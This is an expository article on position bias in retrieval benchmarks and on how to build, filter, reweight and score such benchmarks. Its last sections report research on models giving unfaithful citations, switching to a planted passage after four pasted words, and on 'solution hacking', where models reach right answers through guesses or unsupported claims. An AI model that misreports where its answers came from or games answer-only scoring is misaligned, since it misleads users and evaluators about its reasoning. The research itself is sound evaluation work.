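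A retriever's position preference also affects systems that use it to find text for a language model. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer SQuAD questions using the top passage from each version of their Qwen3-0.6B retriever. With the version trained on beginnings, F1 fell from 52.3 when the answer was earliest in the passage to 28.9 when it was latest. With the balanced version, F1 stayed between 45.4 and 50.7.

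The experiment's main limits are its synthetic queries and small models. The synthetic style probably did not create the effect, because Qwen3-0.6B showed the same preferences on 66,639 Korean questions written by people, even though its retrieval training was entirely in English. Model size is a more serious limit, since no model had more than 1.1 billion parameters. The team also trained without hard negatives, which are wrong documents chosen because they resemble the right one. Developers often use hard negatives in training, and their effect on these preferences is unknown.

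### When the less robust model ranks first

Yu and colleagues then tested all 32 models on three standard datasets from BEIR that mark where the evidence is. FEVER and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, have most of their evidence near the start of the document. In SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it is more spread out. The table gives nDCG averaged over the eight models.

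| Dataset | Trained on beginnings | Trained on middles | Trained on ends | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.491 | 0.164 | 0.156 | 0.357 |
| HotpotQA | 0.338 | 0.192 | 0.165 | 0.284 |
| SciFact | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.340 | 0.393 |
| Average | 0.393 | 0.241 | 0.220 | 0.345 |

A leaderboard based on the average score would rank training on beginnings first, so a team using it to choose training data would pick the skewed set. That set made every model more sensitive to position than balanced training did. Training on beginnings beat balanced training on FEVER and HotpotQA for all eight models, but did worse on SciFact for six.

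The skew can also reverse the ranking of two different models. ModernBERT-base trained on beginnings scored higher than the balanced Qwen3-0.6B on FEVER (0.604 versus 0.577) but lower on SciFact (0.422 versus 0.624).

Three datasets are a small sample, and FEVER and HotpotQA both use Wikipedia, as the training data did, as well as having early evidence. Training queries about document openings may therefore resemble FEVER's claims in content as well as in the position of their evidence, and some of the lead on FEVER could come from the similar content. Comparing the models only on claims with late evidence would help to settle this.

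The reversal does not depend on BEIR, though, because a benchmark's average is just a weighted average of the scores at each position. FineWeb-PosQ, a set of questions about longer web passages, sorts its questions by the third of the passage that contains the answer. Over three repetitions of the experiment, ModernBERT-base trained on beginnings averaged 0.780 for the first third, 0.505 for the middle and 0.409 for the last. The balanced version averaged 0.649, 0.677 and 0.603. If a share *q* of a benchmark's questions has early evidence and the rest is split evenly between the other two thirds, the expected scores are

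trained on beginnings = 0.780*q* + 0.457(1 − *q*),

balanced = 0.649*q* + 0.640(1 − *q*).

| Questions with early evidence | Trained on beginnings | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.565 | 0.643 |
| 58% | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| 80% | 0.715 | 0.647 |
| 100% | 0.780 | 0.649 |

Only the mix of questions changes from row to row. The balanced model leads by almost eight points out of 100 when the evidence is spread evenly, but trails by almost seven when 80% of the questions rely on early evidence. If a search engine's users mostly ask about the openings of documents, the model trained on beginnings is the better choice.

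The tipping point also varies by model. It is about 40% for Qwen3-0.6B by the same calculation, so a benchmark with only slightly more early evidence than an even spread would rank the version trained on beginnings first.

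## Building or repairing a benchmark so that position and summary do not give the answer

Benchmark builders should deliberately set the share of questions whose evidence appears early in the document, because that share can determine which model ranks first. They can set it when writing the questions, by rearranging the documents, or by dropping or reweighting existing questions. Each method has drawbacks, and each can introduce a new pattern for systems to exploit.

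### Choosing targets evenly across each document

Builders can decide where an answer should lie before anyone writes the question. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, did this for PosIR, which has a dataset for each of 31 subject areas in each of 10 languages, or 310 in all. They started with English and Chinese documents of up to about 2,000 tokens and built the questions as follows:

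1. Pick a document and, at random, its first, middle or final third.
2. Show a language model the whole document and ask for questions whose answers come mainly from that third.
3. Have the model copy out the exact passage that answers each question, called the reference span. Drop the question if no single passage does.
4. Delete the span and check that the document becomes less relevant to the question. Two rerankers and a language model all have to agree that it does.
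5. Search the collection for other documents that might answer the question, and remove them.

A translation model then turned the English datasets into eight more languages.

Step 3 is necessary because the model does not always follow the instruction about position, so PosIR records the span's actual position rather than the one requested. Step 4 also gives some protection against summary shortcuts. If an abstract or introduction already answered the question, deleting the span would change little, and the question would probably fail. But any drop in the rerankers' relevance scores is enough for a question to pass, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that deleting a passage can lower the score just by making the text less coherent. One annotator checked 500 English examples and judged that 98% of the spans held the full answer without unnecessary text.

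To check their generator for positional skew, the PosIR team took the midpoint of each reference span as a fraction of the document's length and sorted these positions into 20 equal bins. The spans were spread throughout the documents, with no marked concentration near the start. The team rightly ran this check on the questions that had survived the filters, because filtering can skew positions that were planned to be even, as it did in the retriever experiment by Yu and colleagues. However, the histogram pools documents of all lengths, so it could hide a skew within one length group.

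Zeng and colleagues then tested ten dense retrievers and grouped the questions by the length of the relevant document. Without these groups, a low score on late evidence might only mean that a model has trouble with long documents. The table gives the average PSI in each group and the rank correlation between the models' ranking in that group and their ranking on MMTEB, a standard collection of retrieval tests. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

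| Length of relevant document | Average PSI | Rank correlation with MMTEB |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 512 tokens | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Up to 1,024 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Up to 1,536 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Up to 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The models became more sensitive to position as documents got longer. Most did best on early evidence, but NV-Embed-v2 did best on late evidence, so the questions about late evidence can't simply have been harder. Its PSI on the longest documents was 0.81, the highest of the ten models. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* had found it among the retrievers least affected by position on English passages of 500 to 1,024 words. A model that looks robust on one range of lengths and languages can therefore look fragile on another.

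Correlations from ten models are imprecise, but some individual changes are large. KaLM-Embedding-12B ranked first on MMTEB and ninth on PosIR's longest documents. Its nDCG fell from 74 on the shortest documents to 28 on the longest, while its PSI rose only to 0.32. Length seems to have hurt its performance more than position did, and a test without length groups could not have separated the two effects.

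Most of the work in targeting all parts of a document evenly is generating and checking the questions. When *Myopic Trap* used a model to write questions about particular chunks of web pages, about 40% were unanswerable or did not fit the chunk. The paper then had the model write an answer along with each question, and found no significant problems in a sample of 100.

Question wording can create a new shortcut by giving away the answer's location. If questions about the final third often begin "What does the report recommend", a system can go straight to the end. Builders can check for this by training a probe to guess the intended third from the question alone. If the wording doesn't reveal the location, the probe should be right about a third of the time. Filters can also favor certain systems. PosIR keeps only questions on which its rerankers behaved as expected, so similar rerankers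 may score too well on it.

### Requiring evidence from distant parts

A question that needs two passages is harder to answer from one end of a document. In the hypothetical benchmark of 400 documents, always returning the first and last parts finds 55% of the answers. If every question needed two passages, each placed independently with the same skew, both would be in those parts only about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55).

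To write such a question, a builder picks two facts from different parts of the document and asks something that depends on both. For the bridge report, the question might be how many days passed between the closure and the start of repairs, if the first sentence gives the closing date and the 36th gives the date repairs began. The builder then deletes each passage in turn and checks that the question becomes unanswerable. If it can still be answered, either one passage was enough or the abstract had already combined the two facts.

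Requiring the passages to be far apart creates a position pattern of its own. If a document has ten parts and the passages must be at least five parts apart, fifteen pairs qualify. Part 1 appears in five of them, but part 5 appears in only one. If the builder uses all fifteen pairs equally often, the evidence is concentrated at both ends of the document. A system that read only the first two and last two parts would have both passages for 4 of the 15 pairs, or 27%. Without the distance rule, it would have both for 6 of the 45 possible pairs, or 13%.

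A minimum distance of less than five parts, such as three, lets the builder vary the distance between the two passages and still use every part equally often. Pairing part 1 with part 6, part 2 with part 7, and so on also uses every part equally often, but a system that has found one passage can then work out exactly where the other is.

These questions take longer to write, and their scores are harder to interpret. A system that finds any one passage 90% of the time will find both of two passages 81% of the time and all of four passages 66% of the time, before it has tried to combine them. Builders can ask about each fact separately to learn whether a system failed to find the evidence or failed to combine it.

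### Moving or inserting the evidence

Moving the same passage to different places isolates the effect of position, because the question and answer stay the same, but the move can leave signs that the text was edited. Suppose sentence 31 of the bridge report reads "They also found a cracked steel bearing near pier four." At the top of the report, "they" and "also" would refer to nothing. If the next sentence was originally "It had probably been there for years", its "it" would now seem to refer to something else. The report would also mention the inspectors' discovery before it mentioned any inspection.

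Inserting new text into a document introduces a change of style. BABILong's short statements about who went where stand out in a passage from an old novel, and a system could learn to look for plain modern sentences. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* warns that inserting relevant text at set positions risks such artifacts and makes a test less realistic. Its method leaves documents unchanged and sorts existing questions by where their answers appear. This takes very little work, but each position then has different questions, and some may be harder than others.

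A builder who moves text can measure the traces this leaves by training a probe on the documents without the questions. If each document has ten passages and one was moved, the probe should pick the moved passage about 10% of the time. A much higher rate means the edits give away the answer.

Moving some irrelevant passages in every document makes the traces left by moving the answer less useful. If one answer and four decoys have been moved, a system that detects every edit still has to choose among five passages. FarRelevant builds whole documents from unrelated passages, so a break in the text doesn't reveal where the answer is, but the documents are unlike anything a person would write.

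Another option is to decide where the evidence will go before writing the document. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (Wright, Mujahid and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to make training data, and it could also produce a test. A language model first invents a title and an outline. It then writes questions, answers and supporting passages, and assigns each passage to a section. Next, it writes the document one section at a time, including the passages word for word. The model revises the answers and evidence to fit the finished text, and a final check removes answers that the document doesn't support.

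The team made 2,352 documents this way, and a sample of 100 averaged about 3,800 words. When they asked for everything in a single prompt, the documents averaged 475 words and were nearly all alike. Each section makes sense by itself, so builders can rearrange sections without separating pronouns from what they refer to, as happens when they move single sentences.

Section order still matters. Llama 3.1 8B copied its evidence exactly 78% of the time after training on documents in their normal order, compared with 55% after training on documents with shuffled sections. However, shuffling led the model to draw evidence from more of the document.

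Planned evidence can also be easy to spot. One sample passage in Wright and colleagues' paper begins "Writing the unwritable requires a recognition of the limitations of language", in a document titled "Writing the Unwritable". A system could guess that this sentence is important without seeing the question, because it reads like a thesis statement. The document is also entirely synthetic, so a good score on it is weaker evidence of how a system will do on documents people write.

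### Dropping or reweighting existing questions

One way to balance a skewed benchmark without writing anything new is to cut every part down to the size of the smallest. In the benchmark of 400 documents, the smallest parts have 20 questions each, so cutting all 10 parts to that size leaves 200 questions and discards half of the data.

Reweighting keeps all 400. If a share *p*ⱼ of the questions has its answer in part *j*, and there are *m* parts, each of those questions gets the weight

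*w*ⱼ = (1/*m*) / *p*ⱼ.

| Part | Questions | Kept after cutting | Weight if all are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 to 9 | 20 each | 20 each | 2 |
| 10 | 60 | 20 | 0.67 |

Each part now has a total weight of 40, so the weighted score equals the average of a system's scores on the ten parts. If a system ignores everything after the second part and correctly answers 90% of the questions whose evidence it reads, weighting lowers its score from 45% to 18%. A system that correctly answers 90% of the questions in every part still scores 90%.

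Reweighting is more precise than cutting, but it doesn't recover the precision of 400 evenly spread questions. Statisticians estimate the loss with the effective sample size:

*n*ₑ = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²,

with both sums running over all the questions. Here it is 400² / 637 = 251. For a system that gets half of the questions right, the standard error would be about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 after cutting to 200 questions and 2.5 for the original unweighted score. Reweighting also makes the benchmark more sensitive to mistakes in the middle of the documents. A question from part 5 counts eight times as much as one from part 1, so a wrong gold label there does eight times the damage.

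Balancing removes only the pattern that the builder measured. Suppose again that the 60 documents with the answer in the last part are the only ones whose last part has the heading "Recommendations". After the cut to 200 documents, any rule that always returns the same part finds 20 answers, or 10%. A rule that returns the last part if it has that heading, and the first part otherwise, finds 40, or 20%. Balancing also leaves in answers that the abstract repeats, so the builder still needs an abstract-only test or an overlap filter.

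The builder could balance over several features at once, but the groups soon become too small. Ten parts and four document lengths would split 400 questions into 40 groups, with an average of ten questions each, and some groups may have none. Weighting can't fix an empty group, so the builder would have to write questions for it.

### Removing the questions a probe can answer

A builder can use a trained probe to find the pattern without naming it in advance, then remove or change the items the probe gets right. *SWAG* (2018), a multiple-choice test of common sense, was an early example of this approach, known as adversarial filtering. It keeps every question, but a program replaces wrong options that a model easily rejects with ones the model mistakes for the right answer.

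AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes whole items. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), another set of commonsense problems, and works like this:

1. Train a language model on a small share of the items, then discard those items. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000.
2. Use that model to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers.
3. Split the remaining items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one portion and have it predict the gold labels of the others.
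4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its predictions that were correct. An item that the classifiers got right 45 times out of 50 scores 0.9.
5. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a set number and only if they reach a threshold.
6. Go back to step 3 with the items that are left. Stop when too few reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

The 400 documents show why the builder has to retrain the probe after each batch of deletions. A probe given only positions learns to choose the first part and gets 160 questions right. If the builder deletes all 160 at once, none of the remaining 240 answers is in the first part, and always choosing the last part scores 60/240 = 25%. The benchmark then rewards systems for favoring the end and ignoring the beginning. If the builder instead deletes 20 questions at a time and retrains the probe after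 each batch, the probe stops choosing the first part once another part contains more of the answers. After ten batches, every part has 20 questions.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) compares repeated filtering of the SNLI sentence pairs with a single filtering pass. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on each version. The three smaller versions have about 92,000 training pairs each.

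| Version of SNLI | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, 550,000 pairs | 92.6% |
| Random removal | 88.3% |
| One pass with one model | 72.1% |
| AFLite | 62.6% |

Random removal lowered the score by only about four points, so the smaller training set explains little of AFLite's 30-point drop. The single pass was less effective than AFLite, but it also used only one model, while AFLite combines the predictions of many.

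A large drop could also mean that AFLite had simply deleted everything easy, but some evidence suggests that it removed real shortcuts. After filtering, the accuracy of a RoBERTa model that never saw the premise fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. Le Bras and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on a less strictly filtered version and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead systems that rely on shared words. On one type of pair, accuracy was 28% after training on the full data, 46% after training on the filtered data, and 20% after training on a random subset of the same size. But human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% on the original SNLI to 77.8% on the strictest version, and the researchers concede that filtering may remove genuinely easy items.

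### Iterative Bias Pruning and the comparison with random removal

Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite into Iterative Bias Pruning (IBP) for their stress test. IBP removes questions in batches, starting with the highest probe scores, and retrains the probe after each batch. It stops when it reaches a removal limit or no remaining score is above a threshold. AFLite's classifiers usually take the whole item as input, so their scores don't separate easy questions from ones with a giveaway. The IBP probe doesn't get the image or video, so its high scores are better evidence of a shortcut.

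The team achieved its largest reduction on VSI-Bench, the test about videos of rooms, with handwritten filters for each type of question rather than with IBP. The filters used statistics such as how close an object's size was to the average for its kind, and they removed 2,768 of 5,130 questions, or 54%. The table gives scores for LLaVA-Video-7B after training on 10,000 similar questions.

| Version of VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Gap |
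|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters, 54% removed | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| IBP within each question type, 54% removed | Not reported | Not reported | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Random removal, 54% removed | Not reported | Not reported | 12.4 on average |

The score without video was almost certain to fall, because the filters targeted questions that a model could guess from answer statistics, and this model had learned those statistics in training. The gap between the scores with and without video is more informative, since it measures how much the video contributes. But removing questions can change the gap even if those questions were sound.

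Removing the same number of questions at random shows how far the gap moves by chance. Over ten random removals, the gap averaged 12.4 points with a standard deviation of 0.6, so an increase to 16.7 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The same comparison showed that a modest improvement on MMMU, the test of specialist knowledge, could have been due to chance. When Brown and colleagues used IBP to remove 100 of its 900 questions, another model's gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, but in 1,000 random removals of the same size, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8. IBP didn't help on VSI-Bench either. After a version that ranked multiple-choice and numerical questions separately removed about a fifth of the benchmark, the gap stayed at 12.4, against 12.2 for random removal.

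The benefit also varied between models. The hand-written filters widened the gap by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, but by less than one point or not at all for four of the seven models tested. The gap widened most for the two models that had scored highest without the video, which makes sense, since removing guessable questions could lower those scores the most.

The filters also changed what VSI-Bench measures. They deleted 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the easy ones rose from 4% to 9% of the benchmark. The team therefore released the filtered version as a separate test rather than a replacement. The changed mix probably doesn't account for the whole improvement, because a version of IBP that removed the same fraction of every question type still widened the gap to 14.1, compared with 12.2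 for random removal.

After more than half of the benchmark's questions were removed, the model still scored 32.0 without the video. Brown and colleagues warn that pruning can create new patterns in the answers, but they did not rerun their stress test on the filtered version. Anyone who prunes a benchmark for release should rerun the test on what remains.

### How filtering can distort a comparison

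A filter removes the questions that one particular probe answers easily, so the choice of probe can affect the results. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite to the test questions of four language datasets. They repeated the filtering with each of 18 models as the basis for the probe, then tested all 18 models on every filtered version.

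Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model, but the models' ranking changed with the filter. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the original version of MNLI, another set of sentence pairs. With one of the strongest filters, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. When scores are this close together, a few lucky answers can move a model several places, so some of the changes in ranking are probably noise.

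Almost every model fell in the rankings when the test was filtered using that same model, and none rose. This result is less likely to be due to chance. The weakest models could not fall because they were already at the bottom. Phang and colleagues recommend against using a model to filter a test and then judging the test's difficulty by that model's score.

Five people labeled each test pair in SNLI and MNLI, and they agreed less often on the pairs that survived stronger filters. Some of these pairs may be hard, and others may be ambiguous or mislabeled. The drop in human performance that Le Bras and colleagues found on filtered SNLI fits this pattern. A builder who filters a document benchmark should therefore have people recheck the surviving gold labels, since errors that were rare in the original may be common in what is left.

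*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) raises the broader objection that filtering can eliminate whole skills that the task needs but the probe's model has already mastered. For example, if a model reliably finds dates in a report, a filter based on it may remove every question about dates, and the test would then miss another system's failure to find them.

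A probe that isn't given the document should do less of this damage, because it can't remove a question just for being easy to read. Its choices still depend somewhat arbitrarily on the model used. When Brown and colleagues replaced the language model in their VSI-Bench probe with another of similar size, only about 60% of the 1,000 most suspicious questions remained in that group. Builders can reduce their dependence on one model by removing only the questions that several different probes flag.

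### Natural and balanced tests

The strongest reason not to repair a skewed benchmark is that the skew may also exist in practice, as it does in news. A balanced test gives rare cases more weight than they have in use, so the model that scores best on it may be the worse choice for users who mostly ask about the openings of documents, as the balanced version of ModernBERT-base was.

The argument that a skew is natural depends on the benchmark matching actual use, and often it doesn't. In MS MARCO, some of the early skew within passages probably came from how annotators skimmed lists of candidates. Real documents also don't always put the main points first. Wright and colleagues traced the content of reference summaries back to its location in the source documents for four collections. That content was spread fairly evenly through science fiction stories, research papers, and a set of synthetic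 conversations and news, but it came mostly from late in the legal documents. Anyone who defends a skew as natural should have evidence from the intended users' documents and questions.

Rare questions can also matter more than common ones. A person can read the opening of a report in a minute, so people may most need a system's help with questions whose answers are buried deeper in the text. A lawyer who asks whether a long contract contains an unusual termination clause gains little from a system that does well only on the first page.

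A common reply to the objection, and one that seems right, is that natural and balanced sets measure different things and builders can publish both. A natural set estimates how often a system will succeed for a given group of users, while a balanced set tests whether it can use evidence wherever it appears. A builder who publishes only one has to limit their claims to what that set measures.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced a set of ethics questions, offers a partial precedent. It trained two small language models on four fifths of the candidate questions and scored them on the rest, repeating this over five different splits. The questions the models did worst on became one test set, and a sample of the others became the normal one. This lets readers compare scores on hard and ordinary questions, but the normal set isn't a natural sample because it leaves out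 the hardest questions. A builder who wants a natural set should draw it at random before any filtering.

Publishing a natural set and a balanced set can mislead if they differ in more than the position of the evidence. If the natural set has real news stories and the balanced one has rearranged or synthetic documents, a lower score on the balanced set could come from the unnatural text instead of the later evidence. Reweighting the natural set avoids this because both scores come from the same answers to the same questions. It works only if the natural set already has enough questions whose evidence appears late in the document, so a builder who starts with very few may need to write new questions about the later parts of the same documents.

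## Scoring and reporting results against the heuristics

A natural or balanced score still needs a baseline. Suppose a system is allowed to return two of the ten parts of each document in the hypothetical 400-document benchmark, and the parts it returns contain the answer in 280 documents, or 70%. Its success depends heavily on where the answer appears.

| Part | Questions | Answers found | Score |
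|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| 2 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 3 to 9 | 20 each | 8 each | 40% |
| 10 | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| All | 400 | 280 | 70% |

The average is high mainly because part 1 has so many of the questions. A World Meteorological Organization guide to checking weather forecasts warns that pooling unlike cases can hide differences in performance and skew the result toward the most common conditions. The Position Sensitivity Index, which compares the worst position with the best, is 1 − 0.40/0.95 = 0.58 here.

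### The share of the gap a system closes

Forecasters also have a standard way to compare a result with an easy alternative. If *s* is the system's score, *r* is the score of a reference method, and a perfect score is 1, then

skill score = (*s* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A skill score of zero means the system did no better than the reference, and a negative score means it did worse. The correction for guessing on multiple-choice questions is the same formula with random guessing as the reference. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which compares training data for language models in several languages, uses this correction to put tests with different numbers of answer options on one scale.

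A system's measured improvement depends heavily on the reference chosen. Returning two parts at random finds 20% of the answers, so the system closes (0.70 − 0.20)/0.80 = 62.5% of the gap between random choice and a perfect score. Returning the first and last parts finds 55%, so the system closes only (0.70 − 0.55)/0.45 = 33.3% of the gap between that rule and a perfect score. The WMO guide says that random chance is usually not the best reference for weather forecasts, and suggests using the long-term average or predicting no change. For a document benchmark, the natural equivalent is the strongest known heuristic.

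| | Original mix | All parts weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| System | 70% | 51.5% |
| First plus last | 55% | 20% |
| Random two | 20% | 20% |
| Skill score against first plus last | 33.3% | 39.4% |
| Skill score against random two | 62.5% | 39.4% |

Equal weighting lowers the system's score by 18.5 points, to 51.5%, but raises its skill score against the first-plus-last rule, because the rule's score falls even more. The system benefited partly from the skew, but it also found many answers that the rule could not, which the drop alone doesn't show.

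Counting the questions that the system answers correctly and the rule misses is often clearer than reporting a skill score. The rule misses 180 questions, and the system answers 80 of them correctly, or 44%. The system also misses 20 of the 220 questions that the rule answers correctly. The skill score combines these two results by dividing the net gain of 60 by 180, which gives 33.3%.

### When the heuristic is already near the top

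The skill score becomes erratic when the reference leaves little room for improvement. If a heuristic scores 95% on 400 questions, a system at 96% has a skill score of 20% and one at 94% has a skill score of −20%, though they differ by only eight questions. If 3% of the gold labels are wrong, a system that always gives the true answer will score about 97%, which gives it a skill score of only about 40%.

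Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that a skill score measures progress toward a perfect score that may be out of reach for reasons the forecaster can't control. Summaries have the same problem, since two good writers rarely choose the same words. Against the lead baseline, Pang and He's summarizer has a ROUGE-1 skill score of 8% on CNN/Daily Mail and 35% on XSum, but the 8% does not mean that 92% of the possible improvement remained.

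Wheatcroft also shows that dividing by an estimated reference score biases the skill score. Suppose two forecasting methods are equally accurate, with independent, normally distributed errors. Over *N* forecasts, the average skill score based on squared error is 1 − *N*/(*N* − 2), which for 20 forecasts is −0.11 instead of zero. The plain difference between the two scores has no such bias, and Wheatcroft recommends it. For benchmarks, it is sensible to report the system's score, the heuristic's score and the difference, with the skill score as an extra. When the heuristic scores above about 90%, it is probably better to leave out the skill score and repair the benchmark.

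### How precise the scores are

The 70% is exact if the claim concerns only these 400 documents and this one run. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, the score a system would get across all similar questions the builder could have included. Most readers care about generalized accuracy, which a sample of 400 can only estimate.

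A standard error measures how much such an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. If the number of questions in each part is fixed in advance, the calculation is

SE² = Σ *v*ⱼ² *s*ⱼ(1 − *s*ⱼ) / *n*ⱼ,

where *v*ⱼ is part *j*'s share of the total weight, *s*ⱼ is the system's score there and *n*ⱼ is the number of questions. In the original mix, part 1 has a weight of 160/400 = 0.4, so it contributes 0.4² × 0.95 × 0.05/160 = 0.0000475, or 0.48 squared percentage points. With equal weighting, every part has a weight of 0.1. Cutting every part to 20 questions also gives each a weight of 0.1, but with less data in parts 1, 2 and 10.

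| Contribution to SE², in squared points | Original | Reweighted | Cut to 20 per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Part 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Parts 3 to 9 together | 2.10 | 8.40 | 8.40 |
| Part 10 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Total | 3.78 | 9.30 | 10.64 |
| Standard error, in points | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

About 90% of the uncertainty in the reweighted score comes from the seven middle parts. Doubling the number of questions there, from 140 to 280, would reduce the standard error from 3.0 to 2.3 points. Adding 140 questions to part 1 instead would barely reduce it.

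The usual formula, √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), gives a standard error of 2.3 points for the original score instead of 1.9 because it also allows the number of early and late questions to vary between samples. With the counts fixed, the first-plus-last rule always scores 55%, so the standard error of the skill score is 1.9/0.45, or about 4.3 points. A 95% confidence interval for the system's skill runs from roughly 25% to 42%.

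All of these figures assume that each question comes from a different document. When questions share a document, the standard error can be much too small, as Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a system that misreads one passage may miss every question about it. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the number of passages beside each score, with the standard error in parentheses.

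Scores for single parts need even more care. With 8 of 20 questions right, the standard error is 11 points. With all 20 right, the usual formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the system could never fail. These error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. One alternative is the Wilson interval, which runs from 22% to 61% for 8 out of 20 and from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

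Even if a system's true score were 40% in each of the seven middle parts, chance would typically put the best of them near 55% and the worst near 25%, for a PSI of about 0.5. Pooling those parts gives 56 correct out of 140, with a standard error of 4 points, which makes the comparison with part 1 much more reliable.

### Scoring the evidence along with the answer

A correct answer is more trustworthy if the system also cites the passage that supports it. The builder can ask for both and give full credit only when the answer is right and the cited passage overlaps the gold evidence. The answer-only score is also worth publishing. If a system gives many correct answers but cites passages outside the gold evidence, it may be guessing or relying on memorized answers, or the annotators may have marked only one of several passages that contain the answer.

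The builder also has to decide how exactly a citation must match the source. Wright and colleagues asked models to copy out the passages supporting their summaries. Only 11% of GPT-4o-mini's quotations matched the source word for word, so a strict rule would have treated the rest as fabricated, but 96% passed a looser test based on the longest run of matching text.

Wright and colleagues measured whether citations supported the summaries by having a language model rate each cited passage against the sentence citing it, on a scale they converted to 0 to 1. Precision is the average rating over sentences with citations. Recall is the average over all sentences, counting those without citations as zero. F1 combines the two, so a system can't earn a high F1 by citing only its safest sentence. If two of four sentences have perfect citations and the others have none, precision is 1, recall is 0.5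 and F1 is 0.67.

GPT-4o-mini took a disproportionate share of its cited evidence from early in the documents, although the content of the reference summaries was spread evenly in three of the four collections. A builder can also plot the positions of the cited passages and the reference content together as histograms, without access to the model's internal workings.

A correct citation may not show where an answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages that a search program supplies. It calls a citation faithful only if the answer depended on the cited passage. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training can answer without using the passages and then cite one that agrees. The paper calls this post-rationalization.

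Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations change. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages and a question, then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

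The model switched to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set of web questions. Without the added words, the rate was zero because the researchers had chosen passages the model did not cite for that claim. Three versions of the model trained with rewards for correct answers did about the same or slightly worse, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more.

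Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, which goes further than their test allows. The test shows how often a planted phrase can attract a citation, but the share of unfaithful citations in unaltered documents could be higher or lower. Still, a model that drops a good source for four pasted words is probably not reporting where it found the answer. Builders should treat evidence scores as a check on whether a system can locate support. To test whether the system used that support, they can delete the passage and see whether the answer changes, though a system that remembers the answer may repeat it anyway.

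### Right answers by wrong methods

Many science benchmarks have a similar problem because they score only the final answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026) studies what it calls solution hacking, in which a model gets the correct answer but replaces an essential reasoning step with a search, a guess or an unsupported claim. An unusual method is acceptable if it establishes the answer.

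One chemistry problem gave data that should have identified a thallium salt. The model recalled thallium sulfate and checked that its metal content matched the stated 81%, without ruling out the carbonate or the nitrate. Ren and colleagues also count it as a hack when a model, asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product, estimated their size and tested nearby numbers. This example is less convincing because a number has only one factorization into primes, so the final check proves the answer. Whether the method is a shortcut depends on what the question was meant to test.

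To identify hacks, the team had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions by three leading models, one expert per solution. They used 180 of the labels to refine the instructions for a panel of three language models and kept the other 120 for testing. The panel sees the problem and solution but not the correct answer, and decides by majority vote. No model judges its own work, so when a panel member wrote the solution, the other two must agree.

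The panel agreed with the experts on 75% of solutions. It missed 39% of the hacks that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore call their hack rates lower bounds, but the rates could be too high. If those error rates held and fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks, false alarms would outnumber misses. However, suspicious solutions were overrepresented among the 300, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary solutions is probably lower. A separate correction for the sampling raised the estimated hack rates, but the team made it for an earlier version of the judge.

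The main test used 3,528 solutions to competition and expert-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The adjusted score counts only correct answers that the panel did not flag.

| Model | Accuracy | Adjusted | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 10.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 34.8% | 10.9 |
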